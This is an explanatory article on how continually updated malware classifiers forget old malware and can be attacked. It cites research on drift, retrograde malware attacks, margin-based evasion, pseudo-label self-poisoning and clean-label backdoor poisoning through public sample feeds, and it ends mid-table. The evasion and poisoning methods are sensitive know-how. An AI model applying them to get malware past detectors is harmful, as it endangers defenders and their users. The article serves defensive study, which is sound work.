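# Security risks of continual learning in malware detection

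## How malware classifiers work and why they need updating

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that examines a file and estimates whether it is malicious. Antivirus companies use these models alongside older methods and update them constantly, because malware and ordinary software both change. Continual learning means updating a model in steps on new data, with little or no access to the old data. This saves time and storage, but it creates a security risk because the updated model may miss a malicious file that the previous model caught, or a slightly changed copy of that file.

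### From file to verdict

Many classifiers rely on static analysis, which infers what a program does from its contents on disk. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with dynamic analysis, which runs the program and monitors its actions. In both cases, software first turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, which the model takes as input.

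An Android app comes as a package containing compiled code and a manifest, in which the developer declares what the app needs. To build *LAMDA*, a benchmark of just over a million Android apps, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) unpacked each app and recorded the permissions it requests (such as internet access or precise location), the components it declares, the sensitive system functions its code calls (API calls) and any network addresses written into the code. Each item became a column holding 1 if the app has it and 0 if it does not, which gave about 9.69 million columns. The researchers then dropped every column that hardly varies from app to app, leaving 4,561.

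Classifiers for Windows programs use different data, including a file's headers, which specify how the operating system should load it, and its import table, which lists the functions it uses from system libraries. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3.2 million files, represents each file as 2,568 numbers. These cover header and import data, byte statistics, 76 text patterns, details of the digital signature and 88 indicators of parsing errors. Parsing errors are informative because malicious files often have a damaged or unusual structure.

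The model turns the list into a score. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a method that builds several hundred small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Every tree sorts the file through a series of yes-or-no questions and contributes a number *f*. The model adds these numbers and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)))

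A neural network reaches its score by another route, passing the features through layers of weighted sums, but the output has the same form.

The product flags a file as malware if its score is at or above a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold based on the false-positive rate (the share of benign files flagged as malware) that customers will tolerate. With 100,000 benign test files and a permitted rate of 0.1 percent, they would set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest benign score. A lower permitted rate requires a higher threshold, so the product misses more malware.

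The LightGBM model in *EMBER2024* caught 94.48 percent of malware at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On a test set of 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, it missed about 16,700 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3,000 benign ones. Joyce and colleagues note that many real uses require a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, and a product held to that limit would catch less malware with the same model.

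### Signatures, families and generalisation

The older method is the signature. In its most exact form, it is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. A hash identifies a known file with almost no false alarms, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so the file no longer matches. Attackers can make such changes easily and in bulk.

Attackers seldom write each program from scratch. A malware family is a set of variants that share a code base or a builder (a tool that generates new copies), and *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) attributes these families to attackers reusing and adapting code. The boundaries between families are loose. For example, *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) cites the Zeus banking trojan, which has grown into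 556 versions across 35 named families since 2006.

Learned models have an advantage because malware variants share code. If a new variant requests the same permissions or imports the same functions as its relatives, its features resemble theirs, and it scores high even though its hash is new. Variants of large families are easier to detect than those of small ones, according to *Phantomware* (2026), because the model has more training examples from which to learn a stable pattern. Small families are common. In *EMBER2024*, 3,124 of the 6,787 families have five files or fewer, while the twelve largest account for 34 percent of all the malware.

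Joyce and colleagues also tested their model on 75 families that were absent from its training data. Its precision-recall score, which summarizes detection across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.90, compared with more than 0.99 on the whole test set. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the new-family test used 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 benign ones, and the score falls when malware is rare. Still, the researchers conclude that their model detects new versions of known families well and new families less well.

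### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in malware and benign software that makes a trained model less accurate. Some drift comes from ordinary software development. Companies release new products, and a new compiler version can turn the same source code into a very different file. Much of the rest is deliberate, because attackers study detection methods and adapt to them. They do this directly through evasion, which means changing a malicious file so that a trained model classifies it as benign.

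Drift can come from new malware families, which *FARM* (2026) calls label drift, or from changes within existing ones, which it calls covariate drift. It can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Recurring drift matters here because it brings back patterns that a model may have lost by then.

The volume of new files is very large. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files per day in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before (*The number of the year*, 2025). VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with around 70 antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, including benign ones, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026).

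File counts alone do not show how much of this malware is of a new kind. Counts of malware families help, though the best monthly figures are old. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) reports 913 families in Windows data from January 2018 and 976 in February. Only 551 appeared in both months, so 44 percent of February's families were absent in January. Some of those may have been older families returning after a gap.

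Yearly figures are less alarming. *PhantomCall* (2026) compares malware from 2025 with a classifier's training data from 2024 and finds that 26 to 28 percent of the families were new but accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the labelled samples. Another 14 percent of samples had no family label and are excluded from both figures. Because most new families are small, a model can keep a good overall detection rate for some time while missing most of the malware from new families.

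The decline is severe over longer periods. Haque and colleagues trained models on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test normal performance. They then tested these models, without updating them, on apps from later years. The results below are for LightGBM. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
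|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 97.5% | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last two columns matter most to anyone running such a system. False alarms fell slightly as the model aged, which Haque and colleagues attribute to the steadier behaviour of benign apps. An ageing classifier can therefore seem to be working well, because its users notice false alarms but not missed malware.

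Performance also declined unevenly. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Results within each period varied by more than 20 percentage points. The share of malware in the test data changes from year to year, which affects the F1 score but not the miss rate.

*McNdroid*, a later benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, shows the same pattern. LightGBM's F1 score on static features fell from 91.6 percent to 40.3 and then 35.7 percent as the gap in time grew. Adding runtime behaviour and function-call graphs (maps of which parts of a program call which others) raised the last figure to only 47.9 percent. Kamol and colleagues drew up the benchmark's list of static features from 2013 apps alone, to avoid giving the model information from the future. A permission or system function introduced in 2020 is not on that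 list, so the model cannot take it into account, which is one way drift lowers accuracy.

Drift is much milder over a few weeks. Detection stayed high on the *EMBER2024* test files, which first appeared one to twelve weeks after the training period ended. *Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2021 account by the security company Sophos's AI team, describes models that classify the next week's files very well but struggle after six months. How often a classifier needs updating therefore depends on the product and how fast its incoming files change.

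### Three ways to update

Suppose a company has a model trained on all its data up to last month, and a new month of labelled files has arrived.

Cumulative retraining means training on all old and new data at every update. It gives the most dependable accuracy across old and recent files, and researchers use it as the benchmark for methods that need fewer resources. The resources it requires grow with the archive, which Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2022 can exceed a billion unique samples over a classifier's lifetime.

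In 2021, Sophos AI put the computing cost of retraining at around $2,000 per model, so retraining twenty models every week would cost about $2 million a year. Schiappa's companion article, *Catastrophic Forgetting Explained*, said that a full retraining took about one week and that the company wanted it to take about one hour. These figures are out of date because hardware, prices and the volume of malware have changed, but the gap between a week and an hour explains why vendors looked for shortcuts.

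The simplest shortcut is to fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on only the new month's data. This reduces storage to one month of data and shortens training accordingly, but the model becomes less accurate on older files.

Continual learning in the broad sense includes plain fine-tuning, but the methods researchers develop under that name add a way to protect old knowledge. The most common is replay, which mixes stored or generated old samples into the training data for an update. The storage and computation required then depend on how much old data the company keeps and uses. In the 2022 experiments by Rahman and colleagues, replaying a fifth of the stored files halved training effort and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points compared with cumulative retraining.

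A company can also save resources by updating its classifier less often. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were never retrained, retrained at fixed intervals, or retrained only when a statistical test detected drift. Retraining only after drift was detected came close to the accuracy of the fixed schedule with fewer retrainings. A drift test can show when to update a model, but not whether the updated model will still detect the malware it caught before.

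All three methods depend on incoming files, some of which come from attackers. Poisoning means placing samples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a fall in average accuracy on old data caused by training on new data. It follows from the way neural networks learn. At each training step the algorithm measures the error on a batch of examples and shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces that error:

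new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error on the new data

Fine-tuning updates the model using only new data. Because the model uses the same parameters to classify old and new files, a change that helps it detect this month's malware can overwrite what it needs to recognise last year's. Smaller update steps limit this damage but also slow the learning of new patterns.

Sophos AI took a model trained on files up to March 2019 and fine-tuned it on data from April, May, June and July in turn. Each round improved accuracy on recent files but reduced it on files from earlier months, while a model trained on all the data at once stayed accurate throughout.

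Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, describe a tension between stability, keeping what the model has learned, and plasticity, learning what is new. They argue that stability matters even though individual malware samples quickly go out of date, because families and feature patterns persist, evolve and reappear. Schiappa gives the example of malware hidden in documents, which lay dormant for years and returned in 2014, when the Dridex trojan used it to deliver its payload.

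Forgetting can cause only a small drop in average accuracy even when the loss is severe for some malware families. Rahman and colleagues found in 2022 that, on a year of Windows files split into monthly steps, fine-tuning averaged 93.1 percent accuracy and cumulative retraining averaged 95.9 percent. Part of that gap is due to the cumulative model having more data to learn from, not to forgetting. Average accuracy may even rise if an update improves detection of one large family and ruins it for several small ones. It also does not count negative flips, which are samples the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong.

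### Updating a verdict and adding a family

Malware analysis usually runs in stages. A first model classifies files as malicious or benign, and a second sorts the malicious files into families. Updating the first model is domain-incremental learning, because the two classes stay the same while the kinds of files in each class change. Updating the second is class-incremental learning, because new families are added as classes.

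Forgetting is far worse in family classification than in malicious-or-benign classification. Rahman and colleagues trained a family classifier on 50 Windows families, then added five at a time until it had 100. Accuracy averaged 26.6 percent with fine-tuning and 87.7 percent with cumulative retraining, a gap of 61 points. On the malicious-or-benign task, the gap was less than three points. This is probably because every month brings new examples of both malicious and benign files, whereas an update with five new families contains no examples of the others, so the model learns to label files with the new names. Results from family classification therefore exaggerate how much a malicious-or-benign classifier will forget in an update, and a method that greatly reduces forgetting in family classification may not help a malicious-or-benign classifier.

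## How a small change gets past an updated model

An attacker can slightly alter a malicious file that the previous model detected and send it to computers that run the updated model. The altered file can evade detection in three ways, which differ in how the update changed the model and how much the attacker has to know. One of them depends on the margin, the distance between a file's score and the threshold that separates malicious files from benign ones.

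| Route | New model's verdict on the unmodified file | Change the attacker needs | Knowledge the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detection | Benign, but an exact signature still blocks the file | Any change that breaks the signature | None about the model |
| Reduced margin | Malware, with a score closer to the threshold | Fewer benign-looking additions than before | A rough idea of what looks benign |
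| Tailored evasion | Malware, perhaps with as high a score as before | Changes fitted to the new model | Access to the model or its verdicts, or a good substitute |

A tester who runs both models on a collection of old malware and compares their verdicts will find the lost detections. The other two routes leave those verdicts unchanged.

### When only a signature still blocks the file

Security companies use other defences alongside a model to make up for the mistakes that any model makes. At FireEye, for example, these include lists of known good and known bad items, outside intelligence feeds and rule-based systems (Krisiloff, 2019, *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*).

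If an update causes the model to classify an old malicious file as benign, the product still blocks the file as long as its hash is on the product's block list. Neither customers nor testers who scan the file with the complete product will notice the model's error. Testers can find it only by running the model by itself.

A modified copy has a different hash, so the block list does not stop it. The model's score is already below the threshold, so the change only has to leave the program working and not push the score back above the threshold. Signatures that match a stretch of code instead of the whole file may still detect the copy if the change is elsewhere, and a product that monitors running programs may catch the malware once it starts.

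*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, by Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, reports that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for several years and keep producing new variants. Attackers therefore often reuse or slightly modify old samples, and the model has to catch the modified copies. The researchers use the term security regression for negative flips in a security product, above all malware that was detected before an update and is missed after it. They measured losses of up to 3–6 percent of malware after updates, but tested only unmodified files. They also cite earlier research in which commercial antivirus products stopped detecting malware they had once caught.

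Some block lists depend on the model too. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that checks web addresses using a model and a block list that contains errors. The system raises an alert if the model's score is above 0.9, or if the score is above 0.5 and the address is on the list. If an update lowered a listed address's score from 0.6 to 0.4, the system would no longer raise an alert for it. Krisiloff therefore recommends testing each new model on large collections of data and updating the lists to match.

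### The retrograde malware attack

In the *MADAR* paper, Rahman and colleagues define an attack that exploits forgetting, which they call the retrograde malware attack. It has three stages:

1. A company trains a model on an initial collection of malware and benign software and deploys it.
2. As new files arrive, the company fine-tunes the model on the latest data alone, and the model forgets older malware.
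3. An attacker brings back the forgotten malware, either unchanged or slightly modified, and the model fails to detect it.

According to Rahman and colleagues, the attack becomes more successful with each update of this kind unless the company acts to preserve the model's old knowledge. The model also forgets older benign software, so false alarms increase. A rise in false alarms on long-established programs may therefore be an early sign that the model has forgotten old malware too.

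A signature can still catch unchanged malware that the updated model misses. A slightly modified version is more dangerous because it also evades exact signatures.

Rahman and colleagues measured how accurately a model classifies older data after it is updated. They divided Windows files into twelve monthly sets and Android apps into nine yearly sets, and held back test files from each set's training data. After each update, they tested the model on the held-back files from the current period and all earlier ones. In separate experiments, they did the same for groups of malware families. Some of the test files were probably new variants of families in the training data, but the researchers did not alter any files to avoid detection. The experiments therefore show that forgetting happens, which the attack requires, but not how often a modified copy would get through.

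The choice of measure also makes it hard to judge the danger. After update *i*, Rahman and colleagues calculate

AP_i = (P_i,1 + P_i,2 + … + P_i,i) / i

where P_i,j is the model's accuracy on test files from period *j*. They then average this figure over all the updates. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed malicious file as equally bad, and benign files are far more common in the Android data, which contains 677,756 benign apps and 80,690 malicious ones. A model that called every app in that collection benign would be about 89 percent accurate while catching no malware at all. The researchers state that precision, recall and F1 scores led to the same conclusions, but they left those figures out of the paper. To estimate exposure to a retrograde attack, a company would need the miss rate for old malware alone.

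Lost detections are more likely when a company trains only on new data, but they also occur when it keeps its old data. Krisiloff retrained a LightGBM model on all its original training files plus the later files it had misclassified. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 99.10 to 99.33 percent, yet the new model made 246 errors that the old one had not. Krisiloff does not say how many of these errors were missed malware and how many were false alarms, but concludes that retraining "potentially reintroduces old vulnerabilities".

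### When the margin shrinks

An invented example shows how an update can help an attacker without changing a single verdict. Suppose a model calculates a linear score, which means that it adds up a fixed weight for each feature a file has, and classifies the file as malware if the total is at least 0. The old model gives a certain malicious file a score of 2.0, and the new model gives it 0.5. In both models, each benign-looking feature that the attacker adds lowers the score by 0.3. After *n* additions the scores are:

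old score = 2.0 − 0.3*n*

new score = 0.5 − 0.3*n*

The attacker needs seven additions to get the file past the old model. Six leave the score at 0.2, and the seventh takes it to −0.1, so the model classifies the file as benign. With the new model, the attacker needs only two additions, because the first leaves the score at 0.2 and the second takes it to −0.1.

Both models classify the unmodified file correctly. An ordinary before-and-after test compares their verdicts, so it shows no loss of accuracy and no negative flip.

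A tester who recorded scores as well as verdicts would see the drop from 2.0 to 0.5, but scores from two models are not always comparable. If an update divided every weight in the old model by four, the file's score would fall to 0.5, but each addition would lower it by only 0.075. The attacker would still need seven additions. An update could also leave the file's score at 2.0 but make each addition lower it by 0.7, so that three additions would be enough.

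| Model | Score of unmodified file | Fall per addition | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0 | 0.3 | 7 |
| New model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Old model with all weights divided by four | 0.5 | 0.075 | 7 |
| New model that is more sensitive to additions | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3 |

The margin therefore has to be judged against how far an attacker's changes can lower the score. For a linear score, the number of additions needed is the smallest whole number greater than the margin divided by the drop per addition. Most malware classifiers are not linear. In a model built from decision trees, the score moves in jumps, and the effect of one addition depends on what else is in the file. No simple formula gives the number of additions for such a model, so a tester has to change files and measure the score.

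Margins can shrink during an update because training reduces the total error over all the training files. Ghiani and colleagues point out that ordinary training has no explicit constraint that preserves correct predictions on particular samples. For example, if this month's benign apps share features with an old trojan, training may reduce the weight of those features and lower the trojan's score. The score may end up just above the detection threshold, so that an attacker needs fewer changes to evade the model, or below it, so that the model misses the trojan even without changes.

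The closest measurements come from image recognition. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) examined updates to image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. The new model misclassified some altered images that the old one had classified correctly, even when the new model resisted alterations better on average. The same could plausibly happen with malware classifiers, but attackers can alter images much more freely than they can alter programs, so the size of the effect may differ.

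### What an attacker can change

Slightly changing every byte of a program would probably stop it from running, whereas a photograph remains usable after slight changes to every pixel. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways attackers deal with this problem. They can make extensive changes and run each altered copy to check that it still works, which takes a lot of computing time. Or they can change only parts of the file that do not affect what the program does, which is quicker but gives them less influence over the detector's score.

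Attackers can usually add content to malware more easily than they can remove it, because malware needs many of the features that reveal it. A trojan that steals text messages must have permission to read them and must call the system functions that do so. If the attacker removes either, the trojan can no longer steal messages, but an extra permission or an unused function call doesn't stop it from working. When each feature is recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, an attacker can usually only change 0s to 1s.

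Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, applied this rule in their experiments by letting the attacker increase feature values but never decrease them. For Windows programs, they judged that only 17 of the 2,381 features could change without breaking the file or altering what it did. For Android apps, they assumed the attacker could switch on any of the 16,978 features. They also limited the total amount of change, because modifying files takes effort and large changes are easy to notice. In the Android tests, they restricted the attacker to the 200 or 1,000 features that seemed most useful for telling malware from benign apps.

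The Android assumption favors the attacker, because Yang and colleagues modified the lists of numbers that describe apps without building the modified apps. This is called a feature-space change, and it may not correspond to any working file. A problem-space change alters the file itself and leaves it working. Some combinations of Android features may be difficult to put into a real app, so tests of this kind can overstate what an attacker could do.

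Experiments that forbid removing content can also understate what an attacker can do. Some features are proportions, such as the share of a file's bytes that have a particular value, and adding other bytes lowers that share. A malware author who has the source code can also rewrite part of the program to do the same job with different system functions. The rule fits an attacker who makes small changes to a finished file better than it fits the original developer.

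### What an attacker can learn about the model

Tailored evasion requires more information than the other two routes because the attacker looks for the changes that most lower the target model's score. An update can help the attacker if it makes the model rely heavily on features that happen to be common in recent benign software. But changes that fooled the old model may not fool the new one, so the attacker may have to repeat some of the work after every update.

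Demetrio and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about the model from those who can only query it by submitting files and observing the results. With full knowledge, an attacker can calculate which changes will lower the score fastest. Querying is slower. If the product returns a score, the attacker can see whether each change helped, but if it returns only a verdict, the attacker learns only whether the file has crossed the threshold.

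An attacker can detect a reduced margin even when the model returns only verdicts. In the invented example, an attacker who added one feature at a time would find that the old model missed the file at the seventh addition and the new one at the second. If the company had tested only unmodified files, the attacker could discover this weakness first.

Querying also carries a risk for the attacker. Yang and colleagues note that companies collect training samples from shared platforms where anyone can upload files. A test file submitted to one of these platforms may end up, correctly labeled, in the training data for the company's next model. Attackers can also use these platforms to poison the training data.

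An attacker can reduce the need for queries by training a substitute, a separate model meant to behave like the company's model. The attacker finds changes that fool the substitute and hopes they will also fool the company's model. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a random 10 percent of the company's original training files, because information about well-known malware and ordinary software is partly public. For Windows, this came to about 470 malicious files and 1,760 benign ones. The researchers also gave the substitute the same features as the company's model, which a real attacker might have to guess.

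Yang and colleagues looked for a single set of changes that would work on any malicious file. An attacker could prepare such a set once and apply it to an archive of old malware. Changes designed for individual files gave similar results. The researchers tested the changes on malware from the company's training set, so the model had already learned from the original versions of these files. But they did not compare the model's resistance to them before and after an ordinary update.

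In these experiments, the attacker also had to get past a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike the training data. Human analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files and blocked any malware among them. In the Windows test month, that was about 8 percent of the 6,212 files. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass as benign and stay out of those 500.

Whether larger changes helped the attacker depended on the drift detector. CADE compares each file with the typical members of each class. As the changes grew, the altered files stopped resembling ordinary benign software, and CADE picked out more of them for inspection. Transcendent judged files by their distance from the boundary between the classes. A heavily altered file could lie far on the benign side, where it did not seem unusual, so large changes could still work.

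### How cheap variants have become

Attackers can already change signatures in bulk, which is enough to cause a lost detection. AI tools now make more thorough rewriting easier too. In February 2026, ITPro's *'They are able to move fast now'* cited research by the security company Trend Micro, which found attackers using AI to write malware based on published threat reports, helping them recreate particular strains. A recreated strain has new code, so it may avoid both signatures that match the whole file and those that match stretches of the original code.

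Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also expects AI to make attackers' work easier. Its February 2026 assessment, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*, calls AI "a massive friction reducer" but not an "easy button".

So far, little of the malware that researchers have linked to AI seems to have reached real victims. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) reports Unit 42's analysis of 405 samples that involved AI. Some contained code written by a language model, some used AI to decide what to do as they ran, and others merely impersonated an AI brand. Only 12 appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. The rest existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, which are isolated systems for testing suspicious files. Most were demonstrations,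 security tests or files submitted by researchers. The company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) bases the claim in its title on these figures.

The count probably misses some AI-written malware. It covers only what Palo Alto Networks could observe, and an attacker who uses AI to rewrite an old program may leave no sign of it. The count is also weak evidence of how much effort ordinary variants take, since attackers can make them without AI.

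McBroom argues that existing defences still work because AI changes how attackers write code, not how the code executes. This argument applies better to products that monitor running programs than to static classifiers, because two programs can behave the same way but have different features.

The situation has also been changing quickly since the August count. Two days after Unit 42 published it, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the team's warning that the first attacks using AI agents had already occurred and that organisations were unprepared for what would follow. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described real campaigns in which attackers used autonomous AI agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents relied on standard tools, so these campaigns are stronger evidence of faster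 intrusions than of malware designed to fool a classifier.

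## Choosing and checking the data for an update

Before updating a classifier, a company has to choose which incoming files to train on and decide whether each one is malicious. Analysts can check very few of them. *TESSERACT* (2018) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand, while Kaspersky detects about 500,000 malicious files a day. Companies therefore use software to pick files for the analysts and take the remaining labels from antivirus scanners or from the classifier itself. These shortcuts let errors into the training data, and attackers can exploit some of them.

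### Picking files for analysts

In active learning, software picks the new files that should improve the model most, analysts label them, and the company retrains the model on them. The labelling budget is the number of files analysts can label in a given period. A common rule is to pick the files for which the model's predictions are least certain.

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested this rule on Android apps with a budget of 50 labels a month. On apps from 2020 and 2021, a decision-tree model missed 29.0 percent of malware when it received the 50 files it was least certain about each month, compared with 47.7 percent when it received 50 random files. Choosing the least certain files also reduced the false alarm rate from 0.57 to 0.14 percent.

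The benefit of labelling more files depends on the data. In *CITADEL* (2025), going from 50 to 400 labels a month raised the F1 score from 90.2 to 93.5 percent on one Android dataset. On another dataset, the score rose from 72.8 to 82.7 percent, but the model still missed about 24 percent of malware with 400 labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that labelling 10 percent of incoming files gave nearly the same results as labelling all of them, on both Android and Windows data. But a company that receives 500,000 files a day would then have to label 50,000 a day, far more than analysts can label by hand.

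Labelling only part of the data can also reduce detection of malware from earlier periods. Amalapuram and colleagues found this on one Android dataset at every labelling budget they tried.

Choosing the files a model is uncertain about misses those it confidently misclassifies. Drift detectors try to catch these by looking for files that differ from the training data. The drift tests that Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared help a company decide when to retrain, whereas CADE and Transcendent score individual files so that analysts can inspect the most unusual ones.

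CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from it. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes benign files and malware apart. For each class *i*, CADE measures a file's distance *d* from the centre of the class and compares it with *m*, the median distance for training files in that class. Yang and colleagues give the score as

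anomaly_i = |d_i − m_i| / (b × m_i)

where *b* is a constant. CADE uses the lower of the file's benign and malware scores, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class.

Transcendent measures how well a file fits the class that the model predicts. It first calculates credibility, the share of training files in that class that fit the class no better than the new file does. It then calculates the same share for the other class and subtracts it from 1 to get confidence. The file's score is credibility multiplied by confidence, and a low score means that the file is unusual. For example, suppose the model classifies a file as benign, and 60 percent of benign training files fit the benign class no better than the new file does. If the figure for the malware class is 5 percent, the score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

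Neither detector measures whether a file is harmful. A harmless new program can look unusual enough to take up an analyst's time, while malware that closely resembles ordinary software gets an unremarkable score and never reaches an analyst.

### Labels that arrive late or change

Many labels come from VirusTotal, which shows how many antivirus products flag a file but leaves users to decide how many flags make it malware. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* required flags from at least 90 percent of the products, while *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* required only four. Both papers counted a file as benign only if no product flagged it, so their experiments left out files that had some flags but too few to count as malware. An antivirus company cannot ignore those files, because its customers may receive them.

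*Maat* (2020) describes a loan calculator app that a research dataset listed as malicious, although its description and code matched those of an app the researchers had labeled benign. The dataset counted an app as malware if even one VirusTotal scanner flagged it, and both apps would meet that rule. The number of scanners that flag a file can also change when VirusTotal scans it again months later.

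Often, few antivirus products flag new malware because their makers have not yet updated them to detect it. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites waits of ten days to more than two years before labels are ready to use. It also cites a test in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two datasets. If a company trains its model on a new malicious file before antivirus products detect it, the model may learn that the file is benign.

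According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and modify them until no product flags them. A rule that labels a file benign when no product flags it would then mislabel the finished malware.

Ignoring label delay also makes a classifier look better than it is. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) measured 91 percent detection at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent when the training labels included information that would not yet have been available. With only the labels available at the time, the same kind of system detected 72 percent. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, treat label delay as a continuing weakness of research in this field.

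### When the model labels its own training data

A company can avoid the wait by using the current model to label new files and training the next model on those labels, known as pseudo-labels. To limit mistakes, the company uses only labels the model assigned with high confidence.

*ADAPT* sets separate confidence thresholds for benign files and malware. In one Android experiment, the starting thresholds for a decision-tree model were 0.97 for benign files and 0.70 for malware. Each month, the method moves both thresholds towards the model's average confidence in its current predictions for that class:

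new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × starting threshold

λ, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how far the threshold moves. Alam and colleagues use a lower threshold for malware because drift reduces the model's confidence in malware more than in benign files. They also reason that developers of benign apps have no motive to evade detection, so a file that looks somewhat malicious is worth learning from.

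The table compares a decision-tree model that was never updated, the same model with *ADAPT*, and one retrained on correct labels.

| Test data | Malware missed, no update | With *ADAPT* | With correct labels | Benign files flagged, no update → *ADAPT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% → 0.24% |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% → 2.26% |
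| Windows, 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% → 0.24% |
| Windows, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% → 4.45% |

Pseudo-labels helped on all four datasets, but on the recent Android apps, where drift was severe, they helped less than half as much as correct labels did. *ADAPT* also creates varied copies of its training files, which may explain why it beat correct labels on the 2018 Windows data.

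A model that trains on its own predicted labels can learn its mistakes and become more confident in them, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. Adaptive Random Forest, an older self-training method, ended up flagging 91.8 percent of benign files as malicious on the 2018 Windows data. Alam and colleagues attribute such failures to self-poisoning and poorly suited thresholds.

Evasive malware can cause the same problem in the other direction. If an attacker modifies a malicious file so that the model is 99 percent confident that it is benign, the file exceeds the 0.97 threshold and enters the training data with a benign label. The next model learns to give similar files lower malware scores, so later variants evade detection more easily. A strict threshold removes only files with low-confidence predictions, so it would not exclude this one, and active learning that selects uncertain files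 would not send it to an analyst.

Malware can enter this way even if nobody has tailored it to the model. When Alam and colleagues tested a family classifier on Windows families absent from its training data, it labelled 6.6 to 9.8 percent of the files benign. They leave defence against deliberate poisoning of the unlabelled files as an open problem.

### Poisoning through the sample feed

A company that trains a model once can, in principle, examine the training data at length, but one that updates its model every month accepts a new batch of outside files each time. An attacker who fails one month can try again the next. D'Onghia and colleagues list several ways to compromise the training data. An attacker can upload files to a public scanning service, or run the antivirus product and let it send unknown files to the vendor. An employee could tamper with the data directly, and a vendor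 that builds its product on a competitor's engine has to trust that company too.

Attackers often try to insert a backdoor, which makes the model classify any file containing a particular pattern, called a trigger, as benign. The model works normally on other files, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

An attacker who controls the labels can add malware containing the trigger to the training data and label it benign. An outsider usually lacks that control but can submit harmless programs that contain the trigger, which analysts will correctly label benign. The model may then learn to associate the trigger with benign software and later accept malware that contains it. Checking labels does not stop this attack, known as clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies sample feeds as an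 entry point for it.

In 2023, D'Onghia and colleagues tested such attacks on MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that detect Windows malware by reading a program's raw bytes. They trained each network on 500,000 files, with malware from 2015 to 2017, then updated it with about 64,000 files, with malware from 2018. They added bytes to real files in places that do not affect how a program runs, and tested the backdoors on 4,000 malicious files.

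| What the attacker controls or knows | Model | Poisoned share of the update | Malware with the trigger that was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the labels | MalConv | 30% | 91% |
| Cannot change labels; simple trigger | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| Cannot change labels; simple trigger | AvastNet | 5% | 39.4% |
| Cannot change labels; knows the whole model | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |
| Cannot change labels; knows the design and 20% of the original training data | MalConv | 3% | 38% |
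| Cannot change labels; knows only the design | MalConv | 9% | 32% |

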